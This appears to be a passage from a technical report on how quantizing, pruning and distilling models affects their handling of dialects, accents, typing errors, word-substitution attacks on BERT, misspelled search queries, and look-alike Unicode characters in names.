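As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test that puts the same questions, in standard English and in a non-standard dialect, to a full model and its quantized version. The closest is by Afariogun, Jenrola and Nezami (2026), in *Offline AI Modules*, a project on voice assistants for places in Africa with poor internet access. They had three small models sort news articles into entertainment, health, politics and sports, with 80 articles in each of five languages. Two of the languages were English and Nigerian Pidgin, which grew out of English but which linguists usually treat as a language of its own. The two Gemma models got this many articles right:

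| Model | English, full | English, 4 bits | Pidgin, full | Pidgin, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 71 | 71 | 76 | 77 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 62 | 66 | 66 | 71 |

Neither model lost accuracy on Pidgin when compressed to 4 bits, and in both, the change in correctly sorted articles was better by one on Pidgin than on English. But the test has so few articles that it could easily miss an extra loss of several points on Pidgin. The Pidgin articles are also not translations of the English ones. Sorting news by topic takes little understanding, since a word like "goal" or "election" is often enough to identify the topic.

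The same experiment shows that perplexity can mislead. With 4-bit storage, both Gemma models became more accurate on Pidgin, even though their perplexity rose by about 6% on Pidgin and 3% on English, which would suggest more damage to Pidgin. At 5 bits, Gemma 4's perplexity fell by 3 to 5% on both languages. Afariogun and colleagues attribute this drop to measurement uncertainty, so increases of a similar size may not mean much either.

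*An AI-Based Adaptive Learning Platform for Multilingual and Low-Resource Educational Contexts* (Everistus et al., 2026) reports that a 4-bit model's written Nigerian Pidgin often sounded like a direct translation from English, while the 8-bit version sounded more natural. The comparison was with GPT-4o, a different model, so the result doesn't show what the model lost through quantization. A model could also write stiff Pidgin and still understand it well.

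The material for a proper test already exists. Yang's version of ReDial has slightly more pairs than the invented test described earlier, probably enough to detect a similar extra loss. Several of the models Yang ran on it are open, so anyone can quantize them.

### Speech recognition with fewer weights

The clearest case of compression widening a gap between groups involves speech, not text. In *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) compressed OpenAI's Whisper speech-to-text models and measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

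One study used Wanda, a pruning method, to remove half of the 1.55 billion weights in the speech recognition model Whisper-large-v3, then tested the model on Fair-Speech, a collection of 26,471 recorded voice commands. Black speakers already had the highest error rate, at about 9.8%, and it rose by 7.89 percentage points. Asian speakers had the lowest, at about 3.3%, and it rose by 0.43 points, so the gap between the two groups grew by 111%. No group except Black speakers had a rise of more than 1.5 points, and White speakers' rate stayed the same. If correcting one error takes five seconds, the additional time a Black speaker needs compared with an Asian speaker went from 30 to 64 seconds per minute of speech.

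The researchers adjusted for noise in the recordings, which could have caused the gaps between ethnic groups, but this made the ratio between the worst- and best-served groups 15% larger on average. When Whisper compared five candidate transcripts instead of settling on one word at a time, the gap grew by 86% rather than 111%, but transcription took about twice as much computation.

The speakers in Fair-Speech read their commands aloud, so they presumably used much the same grammar. The result therefore concerns pronunciation and has little bearing on how a text model handles a sentence that omits "is". The researchers tested pruning only on Whisper. They tested one model from another developer, IBM, but only at 8 bits, where the gap hardly changed.

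Quantizing Whisper did less harm than pruning it, except in the smallest models. Across all models and test sets, 8-bit storage significantly raised the error rate in only 7 of 427 comparisons for individual groups. On Whisper-tiny, which has 39 million weights and is small enough for cheap devices, a 4-bit method called HQQ raised the error rate for all seven accents in Common Voice, another collection of recordings. The increase was 5.45 points for Canadian speakers and 13.19 points for African speakers. A second 4-bit method, NF4, raised it significantly for five of the seven accents. On the largest model, HQQ significantly raised errors for none of 63 African accents and NF4 for three, so which method does less harm may depend on the model.

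Some of the failures were much worse than a few wrong words. Whisper sometimes gets stuck and fills the transcript with the same phrase over and over. Ginjala and colleagues flagged a transcript if it contained more than five repeated five-word sequences or was more than three times as long as what the speaker had said. The following table covers Whisper-tiny on recordings of speakers with three West African accents:

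| Accent | Recordings | Flagged, full model | Flagged, 4 bits (HQQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanuri | 66 | 3 (4.5%) | 20 (30.3%) |
| Hausa | 196 | 3 (1.5%) | 18 (9.2%) |
| Yoruba | 648 | 8 (1.2%) | 41 (6.3%) |

The rate rose five- to sevenfold for these accents, and the increases remained significant under looser and stricter definitions of a flagged transcript. Over all the African accents, it rose almost fourfold, from 1.5% to 5.8%, which means much of the increase was shared across them. On Whisper-large-v3, HQQ didn't significantly raise the rate for any accent.

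### How a ratio can improve while everyone loses

Ginjala and colleagues also summarise each test by dividing the error rate of the worst-served group by that of the best-served group. This ratio can improve even though both groups get worse transcripts, as it did when they stored Whisper-base, the second-smallest model, in 4 bits:

| Whisper-base on Common Voice | Canadian accent | African accent | Difference | Ratio |
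|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 9.6% | 24.9% | 15.3 points | 2.59 |
| 4 bits (HQQ) | 12.3% | 27.8% | 15.5 points | 2.26 |

Speakers with an African accent lost 2.9 points and Canadians lost 2.7, so the difference grew slightly. The ratio fell because the Canadian rate was low to begin with. An extra 2.7 points increased it by 28%, whereas 2.9 points increased the African rate by only 12%. If the worst-served group has error rate W and loses w points, and the best-served group has error rate B and loses b points, the ratio falls whenever

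w / b < W / B

Here W / B is 2.59, so the ratio would not have risen even if African speakers had lost almost 7 points, compared with the Canadians' 2.7.

The two measures disagreed more sharply when the researchers removed half the weights from models of different sizes. These are the changes for Black and Asian speakers on Fair-Speech:

| Model | Change in the ratio | Change in the difference |
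|---|---|---|
| Whisper-base | −34% | +24% |
| Whisper-small | −2% | +52% |
| Whisper-medium | +35% | +88% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | +58% | +111% |

Pruning Whisper-base increased the additional errors that Black speakers had to correct by a quarter, even though the ratio alone made the model look a third fairer. The same thing happened when Wanda removed 60% of Llama-2's weights. The perplexity ratio fell from 1.44 to 1.31, but only because the model became more than twice as bad at predicting both sets of tweets.

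The good results for distillation are also measured as ratios. Ginjala and colleagues compared three distilled versions of Whisper with the models they were distilled from, at several precisions and on several test sets. The ratio between the worst- and best-served groups narrowed in 21 of 27 settings, widened in four and hardly changed in two. All four cases of widening involved the medium-sized model on Fair-Speech.

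But the distilled models made more errors than the teacher in all 27 settings, by 0.07% to 31.4% in relative terms, and the paper describes every group as worse off. The ratio narrowed because errors grew proportionally less for the worst-served group than for the others. The count of 21 doesn't show how often the difference in percentage points shrank, and that difference determines how much more correcting a speaker has to do.

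The difference can also mislead when a model fails at nearly everything, so a tester should publish each group's score before and after compression. Readers can then work out either measure.

### Does compression hurt rare inputs most?

Research on image recognition and multilingual text led to the prediction that compression most harms inputs that were rare in training. Pruning could plausibly cause this. The pruning method Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signals that reach it while the model processes sample inputs, then removes low-scoring weights. In a simplified example, a weight of 0.5 that matters mainly for rare inputs might receive an average signal of 0.1 and score 0.05, while a weight of 0.1 in constant use might receive an average signal of 1 and score 0.1. Wanda would remove the larger weight. For Whisper, the samples were 128 recordings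 from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings in which many accents are presumably rare.

The opposing prediction is that compression hurts all inputs equally. This fits quantization better, because rounding affects every weight in a group, not just those that serve rare inputs. But rounding can still do more harm on unfamiliar text, because it first changes predictions where the model's top choices are nearly tied, and the model may have more of these on such text.

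"Alike" can also mean the same number of points or the same proportion. The next table uses proportions, giving perplexity or error rate after compression as a multiple of its value before, so 2 means it doubled. The figures are comparable only within a row.

| Model and compression | Worse-served group | Better-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 13 billion weights, 4 bits (AWQ), tweets | 1.02 | 1.01 |
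| Same model, 60% of weights removed (Wanda), tweets | 2.28 | 2.52 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights, smallest half of weights removed, tweets | 12.80 | 6.06 |
| Same pruned model, books | 2.67 | 2.99 |
| Whisper-large-v3, half of weights removed (Wanda) | 1.81 | 1.13 |
| Whisper-base, 4 bits (HQQ) | 1.12 | 1.28 |

The results for the quantized Llama-2 fit the prediction of equal harm, and those for the pruned Whisper-large-v3 strongly fit the prediction that rare inputs are harmed most. The other rows fit neither prediction as clearly. Removing the smallest weights from the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 damaged its predictions on African American English tweets twice as much as on standard ones, but on books it damaged predictions slightly more for the standard text. This method uses no sample text, so poorly chosen samples can't explain the damage on the dialect tweets.

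Two other Whisper results count against a simple version of the rare-input account. Pruning widened the ratio only in the larger models, which Ginjala and colleagues describe as the opposite of the pattern in image recognition. Distillation usually narrowed the ratio.

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, tested the prediction on facts instead of dialects. They compressed three newer models with 8 or 9 billion weights in 11 ways and asked them questions about well-known and obscure subjects. The uncompressed models did about 30 points better on the well-known ones. Mild compression, such as 4-bit storage, preserved common and rare knowledge at similar rates. Under stronger compression, the models lost a larger share of their correct answers about well-known subjects than about obscure ones, and a larger number too. They still did better on well-known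 subjects, unless compression had ruined the model altogether.

Wu and colleagues' result is evidence against the claim that compression always hurts rare inputs most, but it concerns rare facts rather than dialects. A model may store an obscure fact in a few weights and lose it all at once, whereas a dialect affects how the model reads every sentence written in it. They also measured accuracy on questions the full models often got wrong, which left little room for accuracy to fall.

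For text, careful 8-bit or 4-bit quantization of a model with billions of weights probably changes a dialect gap little on average, although no test on paired questions confirms this. Heavy pruning can widen a gap a great deal, and in very small models even 4-bit storage may widen it.

Ginjala and colleagues can't say whether the increase in Black speakers' errors after Wanda pruning came from removing weights that mattered mainly for their speech. Dropped words account for 61% of that increase and 34% of the increase for Asian speakers, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. They propose pruning the same model with different sets of sample recordings, varying the share of rarer voices. If the gap shrank as that share rose, the choice of samples would be at least part of the cause.

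## Testing full and compressed models on typing errors

Typing errors are easier to test than dialect because software can add them to any question with a known answer, without speakers having to rewrite the text. A tester can also make versions of the same questions with few or many errors. The test is fair only if the errors look like ones people make and a careful reader could still tell what the writer meant.

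### Making realistic errors

A program that swaps in random letters produces text that hardly anyone would type. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, therefore wrote MulTypo, which follows the layout of the keyboard. It makes four kinds of error:

| Error | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring key | The key to the left or right replaces the correct one | before → befote |
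| Insertion | A neighbouring key follows the correct one | Monday → Mondasy |
| Omission | A letter is missing | tablets → tabets |
| Swap | Two adjacent letters change places, if different hands type them | morning → mornign |

The rule for swaps is based on how they usually happen, with one hand getting ahead of the other. Insertions make up about 15% of MulTypo's errors and each other kind makes up about 28%, because earlier keystroke research found that insertions are rarer.

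The error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of words. For each error, MulTypo picks a word with a probability proportional to the square root of its length, so it picks "tablets" about 1.9 times as often as "so". It then picks a letter, never the first and most often one near the end, because people rarely mistype the start of a word. Once a word has an error, its chance of getting another is halved. These rules could turn a 20-word sentence into the following:

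| Error rate | Text |
|---|---|
| 0% | Anna must not take her two morning tablets before the blood test on Monday unless the clinic nurse says so. |
| 10% | Anna must not take her two mornign tabets before the blood test on Monday unless the clinic nurse says so. |
| 40% | Anna must not take her two mornign tabets befote the bloid test on Mondasy unelss the clinc nirse says so. |

To check that the errors looked real, Zhao and colleagues showed people 30 misspelled sentences in their language. MulTypo had altered half of them, and a program that ignored keyboard layout had altered the rest. English readers found an average of 10.0 of MulTypo's 15 sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the other program's. MulTypo did better in all twelve languages except Arabic. Sentences with more errors looked less natural in every language, so an error rate of 10% represents real messages better than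 40% or 70%, which serve as stress tests.

MulTypo may still understate the harm that real typing errors do. Zhao and colleagues also took real misspellings from Wikipedia's editing history and inserted them at the same rates. At an error rate of 40%, a Gemma model with 4 billion weights solved 36.2% of school mathematics problems with the Wikipedia errors and 42.7% with MulTypo's. Across five tasks and three error rates, MulTypo's errors did less harm than both the Wikipedia errors and those from the program that ignores keyboard layout in 12 of 15 comparisons. However, some of the Wikipedia edits replace a word with one of a different meaning, so they probably exaggerate the harm that typing errors do.

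MulTypo also imitates only typing on physical keyboards. On a phone, automatic correction can turn a misspelling into a wrong but correctly spelled word. A clinic whose patients write on phones would do better to collect misspellings from its own messages and insert those into its test text.

### Keeping the meaning recoverable

A typing error can change a question's correct answer, so a model that correctly answers the altered question is marked wrong. This is most likely when the error is in a number, name or negation.

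MulTypo doesn't alter numbers, whether written as digits or words, so it won't change "5 mg" to "6 mg", an error no reader could detect. Its list of protected words doesn't cover names or negations, so the tester has to add them. If MulTypo drops a letter from "Anna", the result can be "Ana", which may be another patient's name. A reader can usually repair "must no take", but typing "now" for "not" reverses the instruction.

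People do mistype doses, names and negations, so each needs its own small test set, separate from the main test, because the right response differs. When a dose looks implausible, the system should ask the user about it. When a name is misspelled, it should find the right record or offer the likely candidates. When a negation is mistyped, the tester should check whether the system's advice has reversed.

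For the remaining words, a dictionary check can reject errors that produce another real word, as Yu and colleagues did for French with their list of known collisions. Someone who has never seen the original sentences can then try to correct a sample of the altered ones. If that person can't tell what the writer meant, the sentence should be removed because it tests guessing.

The tester should add errors only to the question. Zhao and colleagues left the instructions clean, since a model that misreads "reply with one letter" fails for a different reason. The tester should generate the errors once and save them, so that the full and compressed models read identical text. Because a random error may hit the one word that matters, it's worth making several misspelled versions of each question. The bootstrap must then draw each question together with all its versions, as it does for a question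 written in several dialects.

### What typing errors cost full models

Zhao and colleagues used MulTypo to test 18 open models, none of them compressed. The models were three sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, from 1 to 13 billion weights, with each size tested before and after its developer trained it to follow instructions. The five tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another, reading comprehension, general knowledge, school mathematics and translation.

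Scores fell as typing errors increased, but by very different amounts depending on the task. At an error rate of 10%, the Qwen models' reading comprehension score fell from just over 50% to about 45%, while their score on the sentence-pair task hardly changed. In mathematics, their score fell from about 40% to about 27% at an error rate of 70%. A mathematics problem takes several steps, and misreading one word early on can make all of them wrong, whereas the relation between two sentences is often still clear when a few words contain errors. The same pattern appeared on harder competition problems, although that test had only 60 problems per language.

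Larger models lost less in two of the three families. These are the relative losses at a rate of 10%, averaged over tasks and languages, for the models trained to follow instructions:

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion weights) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

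These averages cover up to twelve languages and overstate the loss in English. At the same error rate, English scores fell by 5.6% for Qwen and 3.0% for OLMo, and rose by 2.0% for Gemma. The rise is probably due to chance, so other differences of a few percent in the results may be too.

Training models to follow instructions raised their scores on clean text but did not stop typing errors from lowering them. After such training, Gemma's mathematics score fell from about 48% on clean text to about 33% at an error rate of 40%. In many cases the trained models lost as many points as the untrained ones, or more, partly because their scores started higher. The loss was about the same with zero, one, three or five worked examples in the prompt.

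### Typing errors in non-native English

Many people who make typing errors are also writing in a second language. In April 2026, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, tested the two together. They used software to rewrite questions in the English of beginners with eight different first languages, then added errors with MulTypo. This is how Llama-3 with 8 billion weights did on the general-knowledge test MMLU, with the non-native figures averaged over the eight languages:

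| | No errors | 70% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 69.2% | 50.1% |
| Non-native English | 48.6% | 42.3% |

Non-native English alone lowered scores by 20.6 points, and typing errors alone lowered them by 19.1. Together they lowered scores by 26.9 points, which is 12.8 less than the 39.7 expected from adding the two losses. A combined effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects is called subadditive.

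This is partly arithmetic, because a question can only be counted wrong once. Non-native English left the model with 70% of its original score, and typing errors left it with 72%. If their effects were independent, the model would keep about 51% of its score with both present, for an accuracy of 35%. Its actual accuracy was 42%, so the two tended to cause errors on the same questions.

Llama-3 is an extreme case. On the same test, the sum of the two separate losses was within half a point of the combined loss for the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 and within about 1.3 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. Liu and colleagues also report a large overlap for ChatGPT-5.2, averaging 10.8 points, but the accuracies they list for that model imply an overlap of less than one point at every error rate. The Llama-3 result depends heavily on the model's clean score, because an error of one point in that score would change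 the overlap by one point. The clean score is 69.2%, identical to Qwen2.5's.

On school mathematics, the combined loss was roughly the sum of the two separate losses on average. In open-ended conversation, where GPT-4o graded the replies, ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek lost more than that sum. The heaviest typing errors did the most damage on instructions that a program can check. ChatGPT-5.2's score on these fell from 78.4% to 52.9%, compared with 64.3% for non-native English without typing errors. Some of that loss may come from errors in a word that the answer had to contain.

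The rewriting may be harsher than real non-native English, because beginner-level rules simplify vocabulary and a knowledge question can depend on one technical term. Even so, the results support including some test messages with both kinds of variation, since neither loss alone reliably predicts the combined loss.

Extra loss under compression has the same structure, with compression in place of non-native English. Compressing a model narrows the gap between clean and misspelled text if the effects of compression and typing errors are subadditive, and widens it if they are superadditive.

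### Llama-3 in 4 bits on altered text

The most direct test so far found no sign of a widening gap between full and compressed models. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) gave trivia questions to Llama-3 with 8 billion weights and to five versions of it compressed to 4 bits per weight by different methods. They altered the questions in 15 ways, nine of which changed characters, including the usual typing errors, and six of which changed words, for example by adding slang such as "lol" or translating a word into another language.

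They applied either 4 or 16 changes to each question. "What is the capital of France?" has six words, so 4 changes correspond to a MulTypo error rate of 67%, and 16 changes leave little of it intact. Full models lost a great deal, and small ones lost most:

| Llama-3 family, full models | Unaltered | 4 changes | 16 changes | Relative loss at 4 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 33.8% | 19.2% | 7.8% | 43% |
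| 3 billion | 54.9% | 38.4% | 18.9% | 30% |
| 8 billion | 69.1% | 51.9% | 28.3% | 25% |
| 70 billion | 72.8% | 70.6% | 50.3% | 3% |

The 4-bit versions of the 8-billion-weight model stayed close to the full model's accuracy under these changes, and Ayadi and colleagues conclude that 4-bit storage didn't make it worse at handling altered text. Three of the five compression methods, GPTQ, AWQ and HQQ, made the model's uncertainty a better guide to which of its answers were right. This matters to a clinic that passes doubtful cases to a person.

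The study compares the versions only in charts, so the extra loss and the flip rate are unknown. With 1,000 questions per test and answers drawn at random, an extra loss of a point or two could easily go unnoticed. The finding is good evidence against a large extra loss at 4 bits, but only for short trivia questions. It doesn't show whether rounding filters out typing errors, as it seems to filter out blur in pictures, or whether misspelled text has more near-ties that rounding can flip.

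Ayadi and colleagues also compared models that take up the same amount of memory. The 3-billion-weight model needs about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits, and the 8-billion-weight model needs about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. With 4 changes per question, the full smaller model scored 38.4% and the full larger one 51.9%. If the larger model keeps most of its lead at 4 bits, as it appears to in the charts, it handles misspelled text better in less memory. This advantage generally disappeared below 4 bits. Pruning gave no comparable benefit, and removing half the weights made accuracy and uncertainty noticeably worse.

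In a test on programming tasks, the difference between full and quantized models was small enough to be chance. Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller = Weaker?*, compared twelve models with their quantized versions on problem descriptions altered by random capital letters, synonyms or translation into German and back, none of which is a typing error. The quantized model lost proportionally less performance in 65 of 126 comparisons and the full model in 54, with 7 ties. The formula from McNemar's test gives (65 − 54)² / 119, or about 1.0, well below the 3.84 needed for significance. The comparisons also overlap, since they reuse the same models and problems. For the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, the full model usually held up better.

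### Errors chosen to fool the model

Other research suggests that quantization makes models much harder to fool. Neshaei, Boreshban and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Quantization on the Robustness of Transformer-based Text Classifiers*, stored BERT in 8 bits and attacked it with three programs. Each program finds the words that most affect the model's answer and replaces them with near-synonyms until the answer changes. One attack turned a film review's "refreshingly novel ride" into a "refreshfully novel twit". These are the results on film reviews:

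| | Full BERT | BERT in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original reviews | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| After the TextFooler attack | 6.0% | 27.0% |
| After the PSO attack | 7.0% | 16.0% |
| After the PWWS attack | 12.0% | 55.7% |

Neshaei and colleagues attribute the gain to weights stored with less precision, which they say make the model less sensitive to changes in its input. But they generated the attack sentences once and gave the same ones to both models. The full model's accuracy of 6 to 12% suggests that the sentences were tailored to it.

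Almost any other model would look sturdier than it is on such sentences. The attack stops as soon as the full model's answer changes, so that model favours the wrong answer only slightly. Suppose its margin for the wrong answer is 0.1 and rounding shifts margins at random, typically by 0.5. By the formula for near-ties given earlier, the quantized model would return to the right answer 42% of the time, even if it were no sturdier than the full model.

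A fair test has to attack the quantized model directly. The nearest published example is *Beyond Preserved Accuracy* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), which ran TextFooler separately against each version of BERT on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

| Version of BERT | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 84.5% | 8.1% |
| 8 bits, rounded after training | 80.7% | 40.2% |
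| The same, then trained further | 82.9% | 7.1% |
| 8 bits, rounded during training | 83.4% | 6.8% |
| DistilBERT (distilled) | 82.4% | 5.9% |

The gain appears in only one of the three 8-bit versions, so low precision can't be the whole explanation. Xu, Zhou and colleagues suggest that rounding counteracts overfitting (adapting too closely to the training examples) and that further training brings the overfitting back. Alternatively, rounding may blur the small changes in probability that the attack uses to find important words, in which case a better attack might still succeed.

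Other kinds of compression brought much smaller gains or none. In *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, BERT scored 8.1% under attack before pruning and 9.1% after, but the gain disappeared with further training. Distilled models scored slightly lower than full BERT. In *Compressed models are NOT miniature versions of large models* (2024), an attack that used BERT to suggest replacement words hurt smaller versions of BERT more, and the smallest most. Results for image models also conflict with the idea that quantization protects a model. *Attacking Compressed Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that quantized models were more vulnerable than the original when attacked directly.

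All of these attacks on text replace whole words. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test that chooses typing errors specifically to make a quantized language model fail. A tester could run one by trying twenty different misspellings of each question and keeping the one that most lowers the probability of the right answer. The tester should do this once with the full model and once with the compressed model, then give both sets of misspelled questions to both models. If the compressed model does better only on errors chosen against the full model, its advantage comes from how the tester chose them.

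Tests with random errors are more useful to a clinic, because patients don't choose their errors to fool a model. The worst-case test matters when someone wants to get past a filter, such as a spammer who misspells words.

### Misspelled searches

A clinic's assistant may first search a collection of documents, often by comparing embeddings, and then answer from what it finds. A short search query gives the embedding model little context, so one misspelled word can make the search results much worse.

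Campos, Zhai and Magnani (2023), in *Noise-Robust Dense Retrieval via Contrastive Alignment Post Training*, measured how typing errors affect search, using embedding models built on BERT and real web searches from the MS MARCO collection. The share of queries for which the search found the right passage fell from 71% to 41% when they added typing errors. They attributed the drop to the way BERT's tokenizer splits misspelled words. Long trivia questions suffered much less than short web searches. Retrieving 200 passages instead of 20 roughly halved the loss over all the kinds of altered query they tried, but a second program then has to sort through more candidates.

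Newer models do much better. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, misspelled one word in each MS MARCO query and measured how far search quality fell. They scored each system on how high it placed relevant passages in its first ten results.

| Embedding model | Relative loss with one misspelled word |
|---|---|
| Contriever | about 42% |
| DIVER and ReasonEmbed, trained for queries that need reasoning | about 27% |
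| BGE-M3 | about 17% |
| Qwen3, Linq and GTE, general-purpose | 6–12% |

The fall from 71% to 41% is also a 42% relative loss, although the two studies measure different things. Contriever is an older model of the same general type as those in the 2023 study. The general-purpose models in the last row are based on large language models. Li and colleagues suggest that training on so much messy web text may have made them more robust, but they haven't tested this. Larger models in the Qwen3 family also tended to be more robust. Typing errors are no longer the worst problem for these newer models. Replacing one word with a synonym lowered models' performance by 22 to 27% on the same queries.

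A failed search can lead to a wrong answer. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) tested a system that combines Contriever with Llama-3.1 and uses the language model's own probabilities to decide when to search. Spelling errors lowered the system's accuracy from 37.6% to 23.0% on one set of questions and from 27.6% to 17.6% on another. Some of that loss comes from the language model, which also read the misspelled question.

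Compressed embeddings have given mixed results on clean text. In *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026), shortening each embedding and storing its numbers in 8 bits worked well together. Keeping only the sign of each number gave significantly worse results in every category of task, although the software in that test didn't compare the signs in the usual way. *Matryoshka Hash Representations for Model-Aware Compact Semantic Retrieval* (2026) reports that two models kept about 80% of their search quality when each embedding was cut to 256 signs, or 32 bytes. Neither paper appears to test misspelled queries, and no other published figure for shortened or low-bit embeddings on misspelled text has turned up.

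A simple calculation shows why the two losses could compound. If each sign behaves like a random cut through the space of embeddings, two embeddings at an angle θ differ in a share θ/180° of their signs. The following figures are invented:

| | Similarity to right document | Similarity to closest rival | Signs that differ, of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct query | 0.80 | 0.70 | 52 and 65 |
| Misspelled query | 0.76 | 0.74 | 58 and 60 |

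With full embeddings, the right document ranks first both times. With signs alone, each count varies randomly by about 6 or 7, so a lead of 12 or 13 signs is fairly safe and a lead of 2 is little better than chance. To check whether real embeddings behave this way, a tester can run the clean and misspelled queries against both the full and compressed collections, then calculate the extra loss from the four scores. The documents need embedding only once, because the compressed versions are made from the full ones.

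Names need a separate search test. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) gives the example of "Montegomery", whose embedding may not be close to that of "Montgomery". Comparing short runs of letters finds the match easily, because six of the eight three-letter pieces in "Montgomery" also occur in the misspelling. This method can't match "OKC" to "Oklahoma City", but embeddings handle that well. The paper therefore takes 30 candidates from each method and has a second model choose among them. With 30 candidates from embeddings alone, accuracy fell on every test that involved names.

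## Building a test set of names with look-alike characters

A reader who sees "clinc" in a question about a blood test can work out the word, because hardly any other word fits. The sentence rarely helps this much with a name, since "Ana is at the clinic" makes as much sense as "Anna is at the clinic". A dictionary doesn't settle it either, because "Ana", "Anna" and "Hanna" are all real names, and an unusual spelling may be the one its owner uses. In *More than a Technical Problem*, OpenSanctions, which keeps a database of people and companies under sanctions, explains why it stopped looking for one correct written form of each name. "Mohammed Al-Fulan", "Mo Alfolan" and "Mike Fuller" can all refer to the same person.

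Look-alike characters add to the difficulty because nobody sees that anything needs repair. Here is Anna's name in three forms, with the bytes in hexadecimal:

| Name | Code points | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, all Latin | U+0041 U+006E U+006E U+0061 | 41 6E 6E 61 |
| Annа, last letter Cyrillic | U+0041 U+006E U+006E U+0430 | 41 6E 6E D0 B0 |
| Анна, all Cyrillic | U+0410 U+043D U+043D U+0430 | D0 90 D0 BD D0 BD D0 B0 |

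Only the third form looks different, because н doesn't have the shape of n. It is the ordinary Russian spelling.

### From a name to its skeleton

To build test pairs, a tester needs to find names that look alike. The Unicode Consortium publishes a data file that maps characters to prototypes, the character or characters that stand for a shape. For example, it maps Cyrillic с (U+0441) to Latin c (U+0063). A character that the file doesn't map is its own prototype.

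The skeleton procedure uses this file in four steps. The table shows these steps for a version of the name Zoë that has a Cyrillic о, followed by an invisible zero-width joiner (U+200D).

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Start | Z, Cyrillic о, U+200D, ë |
| 1. Split accented letters into letter and accent | Z, Cyrillic о, U+200D, e, two dots |
| 2. Remove invisible characters | Z, Cyrillic о, e, two dots |
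| 3. Replace each character with its prototype | Z, Latin o, e, two dots |
| 4. Repeat step 1 | no change |

Ordinary "Zoë" has the same skeleton, so the procedure counts the two strings as confusable. Step 4 is needed because a prototype can itself contain accents. If a name contains letters from a right-to-left script such as Hebrew, the program first puts the characters in the order they appear on screen.

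Many systems normalise text before storing it, which gives a single form to sequences that Unicode treats as the same text. The form called NFC joins a letter and its accent into one code point where it can. NFKC also replaces stylistic variants, such as the wide letters used in East Asian typesetting, with plain ones. Neither form changes a Cyrillic а, because Unicode treats it as a different letter from the Latin one. Moe and Roald (2026) also point out in *Stringalign*, a description of software for checking transcriptions, that normalisation can't bring look-alikes to the same code point. A clinic that normalises every name can therefore still hold two records for one patient named Anna.

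| Name as typed | After NFC | After NFKC | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annа, with a Cyrillic а | unchanged | unchanged | Anna |
| Ｉan, with a wide capital I | unchanged | Ian | lan |
| Roſa, with a long s | unchanged | Rosa | Rofa |
| Comer | unchanged | unchanged | Corner |

The skeletons in the last column are for comparison only. Plain "Ian" also becomes "lan" because the file maps capital I to small L. "Emma" becomes "Ernrna". The Unicode Consortium warns against using skeletons to normalise names or showing them to users.

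### Where the look-alike file falls short

The look-alike file gives the long s (U+017F), a letter that printers used in the 18th century, the prototype f because the two look alike, while NFKC converts it to an ordinary s. The developer paultendo found 30 other conflicts of this kind in the Unicode 16 data, all involving styled versions of capital I, zero and one (*confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*).

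A historian's transcript of a parish register might well keep the long s. Comparing skeletons alone would then wrongly treat "Roſa" (skeleton "Rofa") and "Rosa" (skeleton "Rosa") as different names. Applying NFKC first avoids this by turning the long s into an ordinary s. The tester should keep the original string as well, because a test of exact copying needs it.

Look-alikes can be longer than one character, as with "rn" and "m". The file's prototype for m is the two letters rn, so "Comer" and "Corner", both real surnames, have the same skeleton. Whether a person confuses them depends on the typeface. In *“oy” is ѹ*, paultendo compared the outlines of two-letter combinations with those of single characters in 245 fonts. Under a loose limit, rn resembled m in 95 of them. It never did in fixed-width fonts, where two letters take up twice the space of one.

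The same comparison found that the file doesn't contain ѹ (U+0479), an old Cyrillic letter with exactly the same outline in Helvetica as the letters "oy". Another post, *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, covers single characters missing from the file.

The file is too broad in other places. It treats the Turkish letter ı as equal to i, because the two look the same under an accent. The Turkish surname "Aydın" therefore has the same skeleton as "Aydin", although a Turkish reader sees the difference at once. Comparing skeletons is a good way to find candidate pairs, but people have to confirm that the names look alike.

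The file also changes between versions. A January 2026 working paper for the Unicode Consortium included a section on entries to remove or correct, and the final data for version 18.0.0 came out the same year. A published test should therefore name the version it used, and anyone who stores skeletons has to recalculate them after an update.

### Three kinds of test pair

A useful test set needs three kinds of item, because a program can do well on one kind with a method that fails on the others.

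| Kind | Example | What the item tests |
|---|---|---|
| One name retyped with look-alikes | Anna Corner and Annа Corner, one patient | Does the system see that this is one person? |
| Two people whose names look alike | Anna Corner and Anna Comer, two patients | Does it keep them apart? |
| A genuine name in another script | Сара, the Russian spelling of Sara | Does it leave the name alone? |

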